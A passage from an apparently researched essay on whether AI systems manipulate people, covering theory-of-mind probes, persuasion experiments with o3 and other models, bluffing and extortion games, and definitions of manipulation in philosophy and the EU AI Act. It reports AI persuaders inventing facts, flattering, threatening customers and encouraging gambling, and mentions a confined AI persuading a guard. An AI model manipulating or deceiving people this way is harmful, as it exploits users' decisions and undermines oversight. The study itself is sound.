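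These results make it implausible that language models contain only a list of tricks. But a record of who saw what may be closer to factive mindreading than to a full theory of mind. Neither study shows that trial and error produced the representation, because these models had already learned from human writing.

Probes can also mislead. Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or the combination of the two. A probe might learn to infer loneliness from words that the network stores for other reasons. Richens and colleagues also distinguish a representation of the current state, such as the Othello board, from a model that predicts what will happen next. A chatbot could represent a user as lonely without representing how flattery would affect her.

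Researchers could find out what feedback training adds by running the same probe before, during and after it. If training on approval builds a representation of gullibility, the probe should become more accurate as training proceeds. If the accuracy stays the same but edits to the representation begin to affect how much the chatbot flatters people, training has probably put an existing representation to a new use. The second outcome seems more likely for a large language model, since using an existing representation takes less learning than building one.

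### Telling a trick from a model

Researchers can also get evidence from behaviour by changing something that a stored trick can't take into account. The simplest thing to change is the targets. Suppose a chatbot has learned to flatter users who like red, and is then given new users among whom the susceptible ones like green. If it has only stored a trick, it will keep flattering those who like red, but if it represents who needs approval, it may recognise the susceptible users by other signs. Failure wouldn't prove that it lacks a model, because a good model of one group can be wrong about another. Cuckoo calls that work on reed warblers fail on swallows, but a human salesman, who does model his customers, may also fail abroad.

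A more informative test keeps the user the same and changes the circumstances. Suppose a user who normally enjoys praise says that her last novel failed because her friends were too kind about it, and that she now wants to hear what is wrong with the new one. A chatbot with a model of her should change its approach before it gets any bad ratings, like the agent that understood Steve's belief. Researchers should vary such details widely. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which language models answered standard false-belief questions correctly but became inconsistent when the wording changed slightly, which suggests the models had learned something narrower than the test was meant to measure.

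The theorem about goals suggests another test, in which researchers could reverse the goal and ask the chatbot, without further training, to get a thumbs-down from the same user. A chatbot with a list of what pleases her might manage this by doing the opposite, so the test should also include goals the list doesn't cover, such as getting her to ask a question or change the subject. If the chatbot can achieve them all, it must have information about how she responds beyond what pleases her.

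But a large language model might pass all of these tests by using what it learned from text, even if its flattery is a simple habit that doesn't use that knowledge. Editing the model's representation of a user can help show whether the flattery depends on it. If researchers reduce the activity that represents her as needing approval and the chatbot stops flattering her, the flattery probably depends on that representation. They should also check whether other behaviour changes sensibly, such as the chatbot's prediction of how she will take criticism. If only the flattery changes, they may have found something that triggers flattery rather than a representation of the user.

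The behavioural tests can also miss a model that an agent has. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned how its environment works but perform badly because it plans badly. In that case, a probe might find the model when their own method does not.

### What counts as a model

People who disagree about whether a manipulator has a model often agree about what it can do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have used the term "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system. Conant and Ashby had already remarked in 1970 that, with so many definitions available, one could seemingly make almost any claim true, including the claim in their own title, by adjusting them.

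Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept a very permissive definition of a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any system that keeps things within a desired range as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This applies even to a doorstop, whose one unchanging "belief" is that the door is in an acceptable position. They treat the model as something the observer attributes to the system, and they allow it to be trivial. On this view, both an orchid and a plastic flower with the right scent could have a model of the bee.

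Thobani wants a stricter definition, in which a model has to make predictions that represent things in the target system, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. It isn't enough for one thing to vary with another, as the length of a bicycle's suspension spring varies with the height of the ground, because the spring doesn't predict the ground. A chatbot that flatters users who like red also fails this test if a liking for red just triggers the flattery. It would pass if it used the liking for red to predict how a user would react to several different replies and then chose among them.

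Thobani's definition is more useful for understanding manipulation because it distinguishes between systems that will behave differently when circumstances change. Under the permissive definition, both chatbots have a model of their users, but only the second could work out a new approach to a user before trying it on her.

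## What does a model of the target's mind add?

A persuader who understands the target can work out what to say before speaking. This ought to help most in a single conversation with a stranger, which leaves no time to learn from hundreds of failures. Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames to test whether people and language models can persuade this way. A persuader chats with a target, who then chooses one of three proposals, and the persuader wins if the target picks the one the persuader wants. The language model was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

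### A bot that ignores rhetoric

Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five of them.

Revealing everything never works, because the researchers set up each game so that a fully informed target prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It gives a proposal one point for each of these that the proposal raises and takes one away for each that it lowers. The persuader wants proposal A, and the scores might be:

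| What the target knows | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Also that A raises speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Also that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. It switches to A if the persuader reveals the two facts in the second row. Either fact alone produces a tie, and the target stays with C. If the persuader goes on to mention the advantages of B, the target chooses B.

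In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It accepted every fact it received as true and picked the proposal with the highest score, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. It answered truthfully about its information and preferences, but only when the persuader asked. The persuader could see both on screen in the "revealed" condition but had to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

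Luck is not much help in this game. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7ⁿ − 2 × 6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) / 9ⁿ

Here 9ⁿ is the number of possible sequences of facts, and 7ⁿ is the number that avoid the two harmful facts about B. The other terms remove the sequences that miss one or both of the useful facts. The probability peaks at about 7.5% when n = 6.

o3 won 6% of its games when the bot's knowledge and values were hidden and 65% when they were shown. Human persuaders won 29% and 22% respectively. So o3 was good at calculating which facts to reveal when it had this information, but poor at getting it from the bot. In the hidden condition, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while humans revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. Humans did no better when they could see the bot's knowledge and values, so many of their failures probably came from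 miscalculating which facts to reveal.

The human results come from an earlier study of 124 participants, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern, winning 78% of games in the revealed condition and doing no better than chance in the hidden one.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind, but acknowledge other possible explanations. The model may have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had learned. It may also have expected a more helpful partner, since language models learn mostly from conversations in which people volunteer things. The bot used another language model to recognise questions and facts, and in a check of 74 messages, that model missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact.

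The human result is open to a similar doubt. A persuader could win by always asking "What do you know?" and "What do you like?" and then calculating from the answers. That rule works on the bot even if the persuader has no general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to choices.

### The same game with human targets

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with human targets. In the second experiment, they assigned the targets values, such as liking safety and disliking speed, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey.

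| Targets | Condition | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |

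o3 no longer did worse than humans in the hidden condition. Its leads there were not statistically significant, but its leads in the revealed condition were.

The samples are small because Moore and colleagues discarded half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. They kept a game only if the target's choice before the conversation was the best one by the target's values. In the third experiment, this removed 65 of the 83 games in which o3 was shown those values, so the 94% is 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers put the discarded games back, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments. But in the third experiment, o3's results with and without the values no longer differed significantly, so it is unclear how much showing it people's values helped.

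To find out why people were easier to persuade than the bot, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, only 2% of o3's conversations, and 2% of the human persuaders', would have persuaded the bot. Both o3 and the human persuaders therefore persuaded people mostly by means that would not have affected the bot's choice.

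Some of these wins were harmless, because a person who found two proposals equally good might go along with the persuader, while the bot kept its first choice. The bot's choice would almost never have been better for the target than the person's. In other games, o3 tried to change what people cared about, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. It also made up details, telling one person that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would go towards restoring kelp and coral.

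o3 asked 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition of the second experiment and still won half the time. People often volunteered what the bot would have kept to itself. One told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most. Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, since it revealed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did. Their own statistical check doesn't support this well. After they allowed for the type of persuader, revealing more facts was not associated with more success, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less.

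These experiments are good evidence that a persuader can change people's choices without planning theory of mind. They don't show how much o3 would have gained from having it.

### What newer models can do

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task in which the model influences characters' beliefs through actions alone. The goal might be to make a character named Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it could let Olivia see the machine in the kitchen, send her away and then move it. Harder goals concern what one character believes about another's beliefs, and a task can combine up to three goals.

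OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks that required a false belief and was the only model to beat the human participants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48%. In 74 of 440 cases, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but got questions about a matching story wrong, so a quiz about beliefs can miss an ability that a model uses when it acts.

This task is closer to the revealed condition of MindGames than to the hidden one. The characters always go where the model sends them and learn only what it lets them see, so the model never has to find out what anyone thinks or wants. Slater and colleagues can't rule out that the models used shortcuts. The story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, also affected the models' success more than people's. GPT-5 and o3 both date from 2025, so neither study shows how good the models of late 2026 are at finding out what a stranger wants.

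### Knowing the person or learning what works

A company that wants to persuade people can collect information about each of them, or it can learn from how thousands of others responded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments where 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale.

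Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, and no version added more than 1 point. In some versions the chatbot received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in others it was trained on these and nine facts about the person, such as age and party.

A reward model learned from people's responses in about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open-source models. It raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the gain averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

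The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of modelling the target. The reward model is itself a behavioural model, although it predicts people in general. A chatbot without personal data could also still adapt to what people wrote during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points therefore measure what personal data adds beyond the conversation itself, which may be much less than the total value of understanding the person.

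Choosing replies by their predicted effect also led the open-source models to make more factual claims, and the share that was accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims may have been a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that seems to show a much larger benefit from personal data, but it combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 rather than a human. The 900 participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received sociodemographic data about them. In pairs where humans and AI were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

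The fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) identified a calculation error. After the correction, the data raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the benefit could be large or nonexistent.

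Other results are just as mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found in an experiment that tailoring political messages to people's demographics didn't make the messages more persuasive, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they say they expect other methods to find an advantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. Appeals written for the recipient's demographic group raised more than generic ones in only one study. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both, so a mistaken idea of the target can be worse than having none.

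A more direct way to measure what a model of the target adds is to give one to a system that already learns from responses. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained two small language models to argue for controversial claims to other language models that initially disagreed. The reward depended on how far each argument moved the target's stated agreement. One version of each persuader learned from this reward alone. Another also received three likely objections to the claim and a prediction of how strongly the target agreed with each. A separate classifier made these predictions from the conversation so far.

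| Persuader | Shift before training | After training on responses | After training with predicted opinions as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 11.8 points | 14.6 points | 17.5 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12.4 points | 21.8 points | 24.4 points |

The predicted opinions added nearly 3 points in each case. For the Llama persuader, this was much less than the gain from training on responses. The predictions didn't help the Qwen persuader until it had trained with them. When the Qwen persuader received the objections without the target's opinion of them, it did worse than the version trained on responses alone.

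The gap widened in longer conversations. The Qwen persuader without predictions made little further progress after three turns, while the one with predictions kept gaining and was more than 10 points ahead after ten turns. A persuader that has used up its best argument has to choose another, and knowing which objections the target still holds helps it choose.

The classifier has at most an associative theory of mind, since it maps cues in a conversation to opinions. It also didn't help with every target. The Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the predictions than without them against a Llama target that was not used in training. Han and colleagues did not test whether the same training would make a system better at persuading people.

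A behavioural model can be enough to steer people in simple tasks. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a game from their earlier choices and rewards. Players repeatedly picked one of two options, each of which sometimes paid out. The researchers then trained an adversary to decide when each option would pay. Its reward depended on how often players picked one particular option, but it had to assign the same number of payouts to both.

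Real players picked the option the adversary was steering them towards about 70% of the time. The adversary assigned rewards to that option early on, and used up many of the other option's rewards when players were unlikely to pick it. The network was useful because the adversary could train on it and make most of its mistakes before playing against real people.

### Bluffing a seller

The targets so far mostly took what they saw or heard at face value. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller who can each reason about the other. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees this, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do their distances from the buyer and their prices.

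Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1. The orange is 8 steps away and the apple is 2, and each step subtracts 1 from the buyer's total. Assume also that the buyer always takes the better deal, although the simulation included some randomness. A buyer who doesn't think about the seller walks to the orange and gains 9 − 8 = 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges 8 for it. The buyer pays, gains another 1 and finishes with 2.

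A buyer who foresees that inference walks to the apple and loses 1. The seller now thinks the apple is worth between 2 and 10 to the buyer, and maximises expected income by charging 5.5 for the apple and 4.5 for the orange. The buyer buys the orange and gains 4.5, which leaves 3.5 after subtracting the 1 lost by walking to the apple.

Alon and colleagues' buyer bluffs because it maximises reward using a model of how the seller draws conclusions; they didn't program it to deceive. With this model, the buyer can bluff the first seller it meets. A buyer without one could discover the same trick by trial and error, but only after meeting many sellers.

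A seller who expects the bluff ignores the choice of such a nearby apple and charges 5 for each fruit, which leaves the bluffing buyer with 3. A buyer who anticipates this suspicion can do little better, so each further level of reasoning helps less, while the computation it needs grows exponentially. Too much suspicion can also be a disadvantage, because a seller who suspects an honest buyer of bluffing ignores good information.

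Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij found a similar pattern in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (2013). They simulated players of four competitive games, including variations on rock-paper-scissors. Players that modelled their opponent's beliefs clearly beat those that didn't. Players that also considered that the opponent might be modelling them did better still, but a third level of modelling added much less.

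### Extortion and the option to refuse

Theory of mind can also protect a target. William Press and Freeman Dyson gave an example in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

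Press and Dyson worked out strategies that extort the other player. One of them consists of just four probabilities of cooperating, which depend on the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the extorter cooperated
- 7/26 if only the opponent cooperated
- 0 if both defected

With these numbers, the extorter's average score above 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does:

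extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much, and it scores most by always cooperating. Let c be the share of rounds in which the extorter then cooperates. In the long run,

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. The extorter gets 3 points in 7 rounds out of 11 and 5 points in the other 4, an average of 41/11 or about 3.73. The opponent gets 3 points in 7 rounds out of 11 and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11 or about 1.91.

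An opponent that adjusts its behaviour to score more points will tend to learn to cooperate, so the extorter doesn't need a model of it. However, Press and Dyson derived the extorter's strategy mathematically rather than finding it by blind search.

An opponent with theory of mind can recognise that the extorter also wants points, and refuse to cooperate until it gets a better deal. If both defect, they get 1 point each per round. The opponent loses 0.91 points per round this way and the extorter loses 2.73, so the extorter has more reason to give in. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing works only if the extorter can still change its strategy. If the extorter is a fixed program that nobody is watching, the opponent loses points by refusing and gets nothing in return.

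People do resist extortion. In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but people cooperated less with them, so the generous programs earned more in the end.

### When a model is worth having

How much a manipulator gains from a model of the target depends partly on what happens after a failure. Suppose there are ten possible approaches and exactly one works on a given person. If the person listens to all of them, a manipulator that tries them in random order always succeeds, after 5.5 attempts on average. A model that narrows the ten approaches down to two saves four attempts on average. But if there is a 50% chance that the person walks away after each failure, random order succeeds only about 20% of the time, and the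 model raises this to 75%.

A company that can test each message on a thousand customers may be content with persuading 20% of them, because the rest still provide feedback it can use on the next customers. The program that worried the 2012 commenters might get only a few attempts if it was confined to a server and had to persuade one particular guard, and a strange attempt could lead the guard to switch it off.

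A model also helps when the manipulator keeps meeting new situations. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson, 2016) compares players that learn what to do in each game separately with players that learn what their opponents want. New outcomes keep creating new games, and the players that learn preferences have the advantage because they can apply what they know about an opponent to a game they have never played.

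Suppose the first player picks one of two pairs of outcomes and the second player then picks one outcome from that pair. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 14,535 different games. The first player can predict the second player's choice in all of them by knowing only which outcome the second player prefers in each of the 190 possible pairs. A 21st outcome adds 3,420 games but only 20 pairs. If new outcomes stopped appearing, players that learned each game separately could eventually catch up with players that learned the second player's preferences.

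A target that adapts also creates new situations, but the manipulator needs to foresee them only if the target changes faster than the manipulator can learn by trial and error. If a babbler grows wary, a drongo can try another alarm call, and a platform can keep up with its users' changing tastes by regularly retraining its recommender. But a con artist whose victim asks an awkward question gets only one attempt at an answer, and so does a child who has to keep a lie consistent.

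## Is it manipulation if nothing intends it?

An orchid that smells like a female bee gets a male bee to carry its pollen and gives him nothing in return. A ranker that promotes insulting political posts gets people to reply to posts they would rather not have seen. The orchid can't intend anything, and perhaps nobody at the company intended to promote insults, because the engineers only decided to give replies a lot of weight. Both cases fit the working definition of manipulation, at least if reproduction counts as the orchid's objective. Some philosophers would exclude both because they think manipulation requires intent.

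### Hidden on purpose

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that is intentional and hidden, and that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. They require intent because, they argue, people know that things they don't notice affect them, but don't expect someone to have arranged those things to steer them. For example, smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a picture of diseased lungs. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print it so that people would drink instead of smoking, they would feel manipulated, even though the picture would be the same.

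The example shows that a hidden purpose can turn an acceptable influence into manipulation, but not that manipulation always requires one. A man whose feed is full of car crashes might feel manipulated when he learns how the ranking works, even if he also learns that nobody planned it.

On this account, neither the orchid nor the ranker manipulates anyone. The company might, if its staff knew why the insulting posts did well and deliberately hid the reason from users. But staff who never investigate the reason can't hide it, so the definition favours companies that avoid finding out.

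The requirement that the influence be hidden is also disputed. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who uses Twitter. She believes that the algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, yet she still feels more resentful of the left after browsing. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated despite this awareness. He also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target noticed it, so whether someone is a manipulator would depend on how alert the victim is.

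Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who recognises the pressure and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. That reply doesn't seem to fit Marianne's case, because she didn't decide to become more resentful.

### Carelessness about reasons

Marcia Baron's account, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, requires a manipulator to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but not to intend to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) says Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard to influence others, the opposite of failing to step in when you should, for instance when a guest is about to drive home drunk. The entry objects that someone who keeps offering sound but unwelcome arguments also tries too hard, yet doesn't manipulate.

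Klenk avoids this problem by specifying what the manipulator is careless about. He says a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Someone who offers unwelcome arguments is trying to reveal reasons, so they don't fit this definition.

Klenk's second condition describes feedback optimization very well. The program that wrote renewal emails did not take customers' reasons into account because its score counted only renewals.

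But the same is true when such a program ends up being honest. If the score excludes customers who later ask for a refund, the program may settle on the honest email, although it would switch back to the threat if the threat earned more. Klenk's definition would count the honest email as manipulative too, if the program has an aim. He can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and he says parents often manipulate young children. Still, his definition is about how the influencer chooses a method, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular customer got a good reason to renew.

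Baron and Klenk both deny that the orchid manipulates, because it has no aim. In the ranker's case, the obvious candidate for the manipulator is the company, which aims to keep people engaged. Klenk would say the company manipulates them if it doesn't care whether the feed gives them reasons to stay, and Baron would say so if it is reckless about how the feed keeps them there. Klenk leaves open whether some software could itself be an agent.

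### Leaving out intent

One could instead drop the requirement of intent. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors defend such a view, but they point out that it can be hard to exclude cases that aren't manipulation. In one example, someone happens to give a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. They conclude that we must either find a definition that includes algorithms and excludes this case, or face the possibility that we don't know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about finding such a definition.

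Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* suggests that an influence can be non-accidental without being intentional if it has a function. For example, a recommender's function may be to keep users engaged. This seems to solve the problem, because a ranker promotes insults because they get replies, whereas the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the other person behaved that way.

The orchid's scent also has a function, so this approach would make the orchid a manipulator. Anyone who finds that absurd could restrict manipulation to targets that can act for reasons. This would exclude the orchid because the bee can't act for reasons, regardless of the orchid's lack of intent. The ranker would still count as a manipulator because its users can act for reasons.

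*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that an injustice explains why a manipulated person behaves as he does, and that the injustice need not involve anyone's intentions. Technology without intentions can therefore manipulate people. On this account, the orchid would not be manipulating the bee if a flower can't do an injustice to a bee. To judge the ranker, we would have to decide what a company owes its users instead of whether anyone intended to manipulate them.

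Perhaps no definition will work. Cohen's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with typical features, none of them necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the target doesn't want and intending to operate the target like a mechanism. The ranker can have the first three without the intention, so it would be a fairly typical case, though less typical than a scheming salesman. This account seems closest to how people use the word, but it is little help to a court deciding whether a company broke the law.

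### Deception without a deceiver's thoughts

The concept of functional deception avoids the problem of intent, but it raises the question of how a signal can be false if nobody means anything by it. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, answer this with a game in which males advertise their quality to females. Each gets the following payoffs, before the cost of signalling:

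| | Female mates | Female refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality male | 2 for him, 2 for her | 1 for each |
| Low-quality male | 2 for him, 0 for her | 1 for each |

Sending a signal reduces a male's payoff by ¼ if he is high-quality and by ½ if he is low-quality. Suppose one male in four is high-quality. In one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males send the signal, and females accept half of the males that signal and refuse all the others.

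Nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. A low-quality male who signals gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 1.5. Subtracting the cost of signalling leaves 1, the same as he gets if he doesn't signal. Out of 400 males, 100 high-quality and 100 low-quality ones signal, so a female who accepts a signaller gets 2 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1, which is the same as she gets by refusing. If more low-quality males signalled, females would do better to refuse everyone, and low-quality males would then do worse by signalling than by not signalling.

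The signal raises the chance that a male is high-quality from 25% to 50%. This is accurate whichever male sends it, so the signal can't be false on the basis of probabilities alone. Shea and colleagues therefore define its *functional content* as the situation in which responding to it leaves both sides better off than they would be without signals. Without signals, a female would refuse every male and both sides would get a payoff of 1. Mating gives both sides more than this only if the male is high-quality, so the signal's content is "high-quality male". The signal is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it.

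Under their definition, deception occurs when a signal with false content gets the receiver to do something that benefits the sender and harms the receiver, even if neither of them thinks anything. If a male bluffs and the female refuses him, he has only attempted deception.

Shea and colleagues distinguish deception from withholding information. In another of their games, the sender uses one signal for two situations, so the receiver chooses an action with a payoff of 8 in both, instead of the best action for each, which has a payoff of 10. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this deception. Shea and colleagues disagree, because the receiver acts on something true and still does better than it would without signals.

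Their definition applies to the orchid only if we include female bees. If males met only orchids, responding to the scent would never benefit them, so the scent would have no functional content and couldn't be false. The scent means "female bee" because females use similar scents and males usually gain by responding, so the orchid is sending a false signal and benefiting from it.

The ranker fits less well. Suppose users take a post's place at the top of the feed as a sign that they will be glad to see it. If they usually are, they have a reason to keep reading from the top, and the company can profit when an insulting post appears there and draws an angry reply. Milli and colleagues' results on Twitter roughly match this pattern, since users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall but not its political ones. However, some users may read from the top only out of habit, in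 which case it is less clear that the position has any content as a signal.

In the mating game, a signal can also persist after bluffers have cancelled out the benefit that females could have had from honest signals. At the equilibrium, females get an average of 1, exactly what they would get by refusing everyone, but no female can gain by ignoring the signal. Similarly, the fact that people keep using a feed is weak evidence that it is good for them.

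### Reasons that nobody has

Signalling sometimes gets the bluffing male a mate, which gives him a reason to signal even if he doesn't know it. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale. The term applies to learning as well as evolution. The threat in the renewal email spread because frightened customers renew, although nobody had that reason in mind.

This lets us distinguish a purpose from an accident without looking for a mind. The program would have dropped the threat if it had not increased renewals, whereas whatever set off Daniel's longing would have been there even without that effect. The test also protects against invented reasons, which are easy to come up with. Someone who thinks a ranker promotes insults because they get replies can retrain it without counting replies and see whether the insults become less common.

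A free-floating rationale doesn't make anyone guilty of the behaviour it explains. That can change when someone discovers the rationale. An engineer who reads the logs and sees that insults get replies now knows why the ranker promotes them. If she decides to leave the weights alone, the company now has its own reason for promoting insults, even though the ranker hasn't changed.

### A thinner kind of intent

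Carroll and colleagues try to define intent in a way that can apply to machines. Intent is one of their four axes for comparing definitions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about the system's moral status.

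The definition includes intent because an incentive to manipulate isn't enough. A system may never act on the incentive, or may do something manipulative only once while trying actions at random. The intent requirement is meant to identify systems that act on the incentive reliably.

Under one definition of intent, by Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this standard, a ranker that chooses an insulting post because it predicts a reply intends to get the reply, but not to make the user angry, since it makes no prediction about anger. The simulated blocker that won by lying down reliably exploited the runner without intending to, because it had only a policy and no forecast of what the runner would do.

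Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of agents that handles such cases better. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. If users started to dislike flattery, a chatbot still learning from their ratings would flatter less, so it counts as an agent. If its developer had stopped training it, the same chatbot might keep flattering them. Whether the chatbot is an agent therefore depends on whether "the system" includes the training. Similarly, an orchid species can evolve a new scent over many generations, although no single plant can change its own.

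The other two axes, covertness and harm, raise different difficulties. Researchers can measure covertness by asking people whether they noticed an influence, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. A deceived bee would have been better off without the orchid. To apply the definition to a feed, we first have to decide whether "without it" means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

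### "Objective" and "effect" in the EU's AI Act

Laws differ on whether intent matters. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require it either, but courts still treat proof of intent as important evidence. This is a problem when an algorithm chose the message, because there is little precedent for deciding what it intended.

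Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) analyses the draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That draft prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The law adopted in 2024 kept these elements with small changes in wording.

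Because "objective" and "effect" are alternatives, a company can violate the rule without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. But "purposefully" describes the techniques, so the rule may still require intent. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot learns to encourage gambling among the few users who reward it for that, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. Even if the effect and the harm were serious, the company could argue that it never purposefully used a manipulative technique.

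If "purposefully" refers to what people at the company intended, that argument might succeed. "Effect" would then matter mainly when a company meant to manipulate people but not to distort their behaviour so badly. The adopted law's preamble says that a company need not have intended to cause significant harm, but this doesn't settle whether it must have intended to manipulate.

Franklin and colleagues propose reading "purposefully" using the thin notion of intent, so the test is whether the system reliably acts to get a rewarded outcome in ways that people are largely unaware of. The gambling chatbot could qualify even if its developers did not know what it had learned. But Franklin and colleagues also rely on Ashton's condition that the system predicts the outcome, which could exclude a chatbot that encourages gambling merely out of habit. That would be a strange exception in a rule meant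 to protect users, who lose the same amount of money either way.

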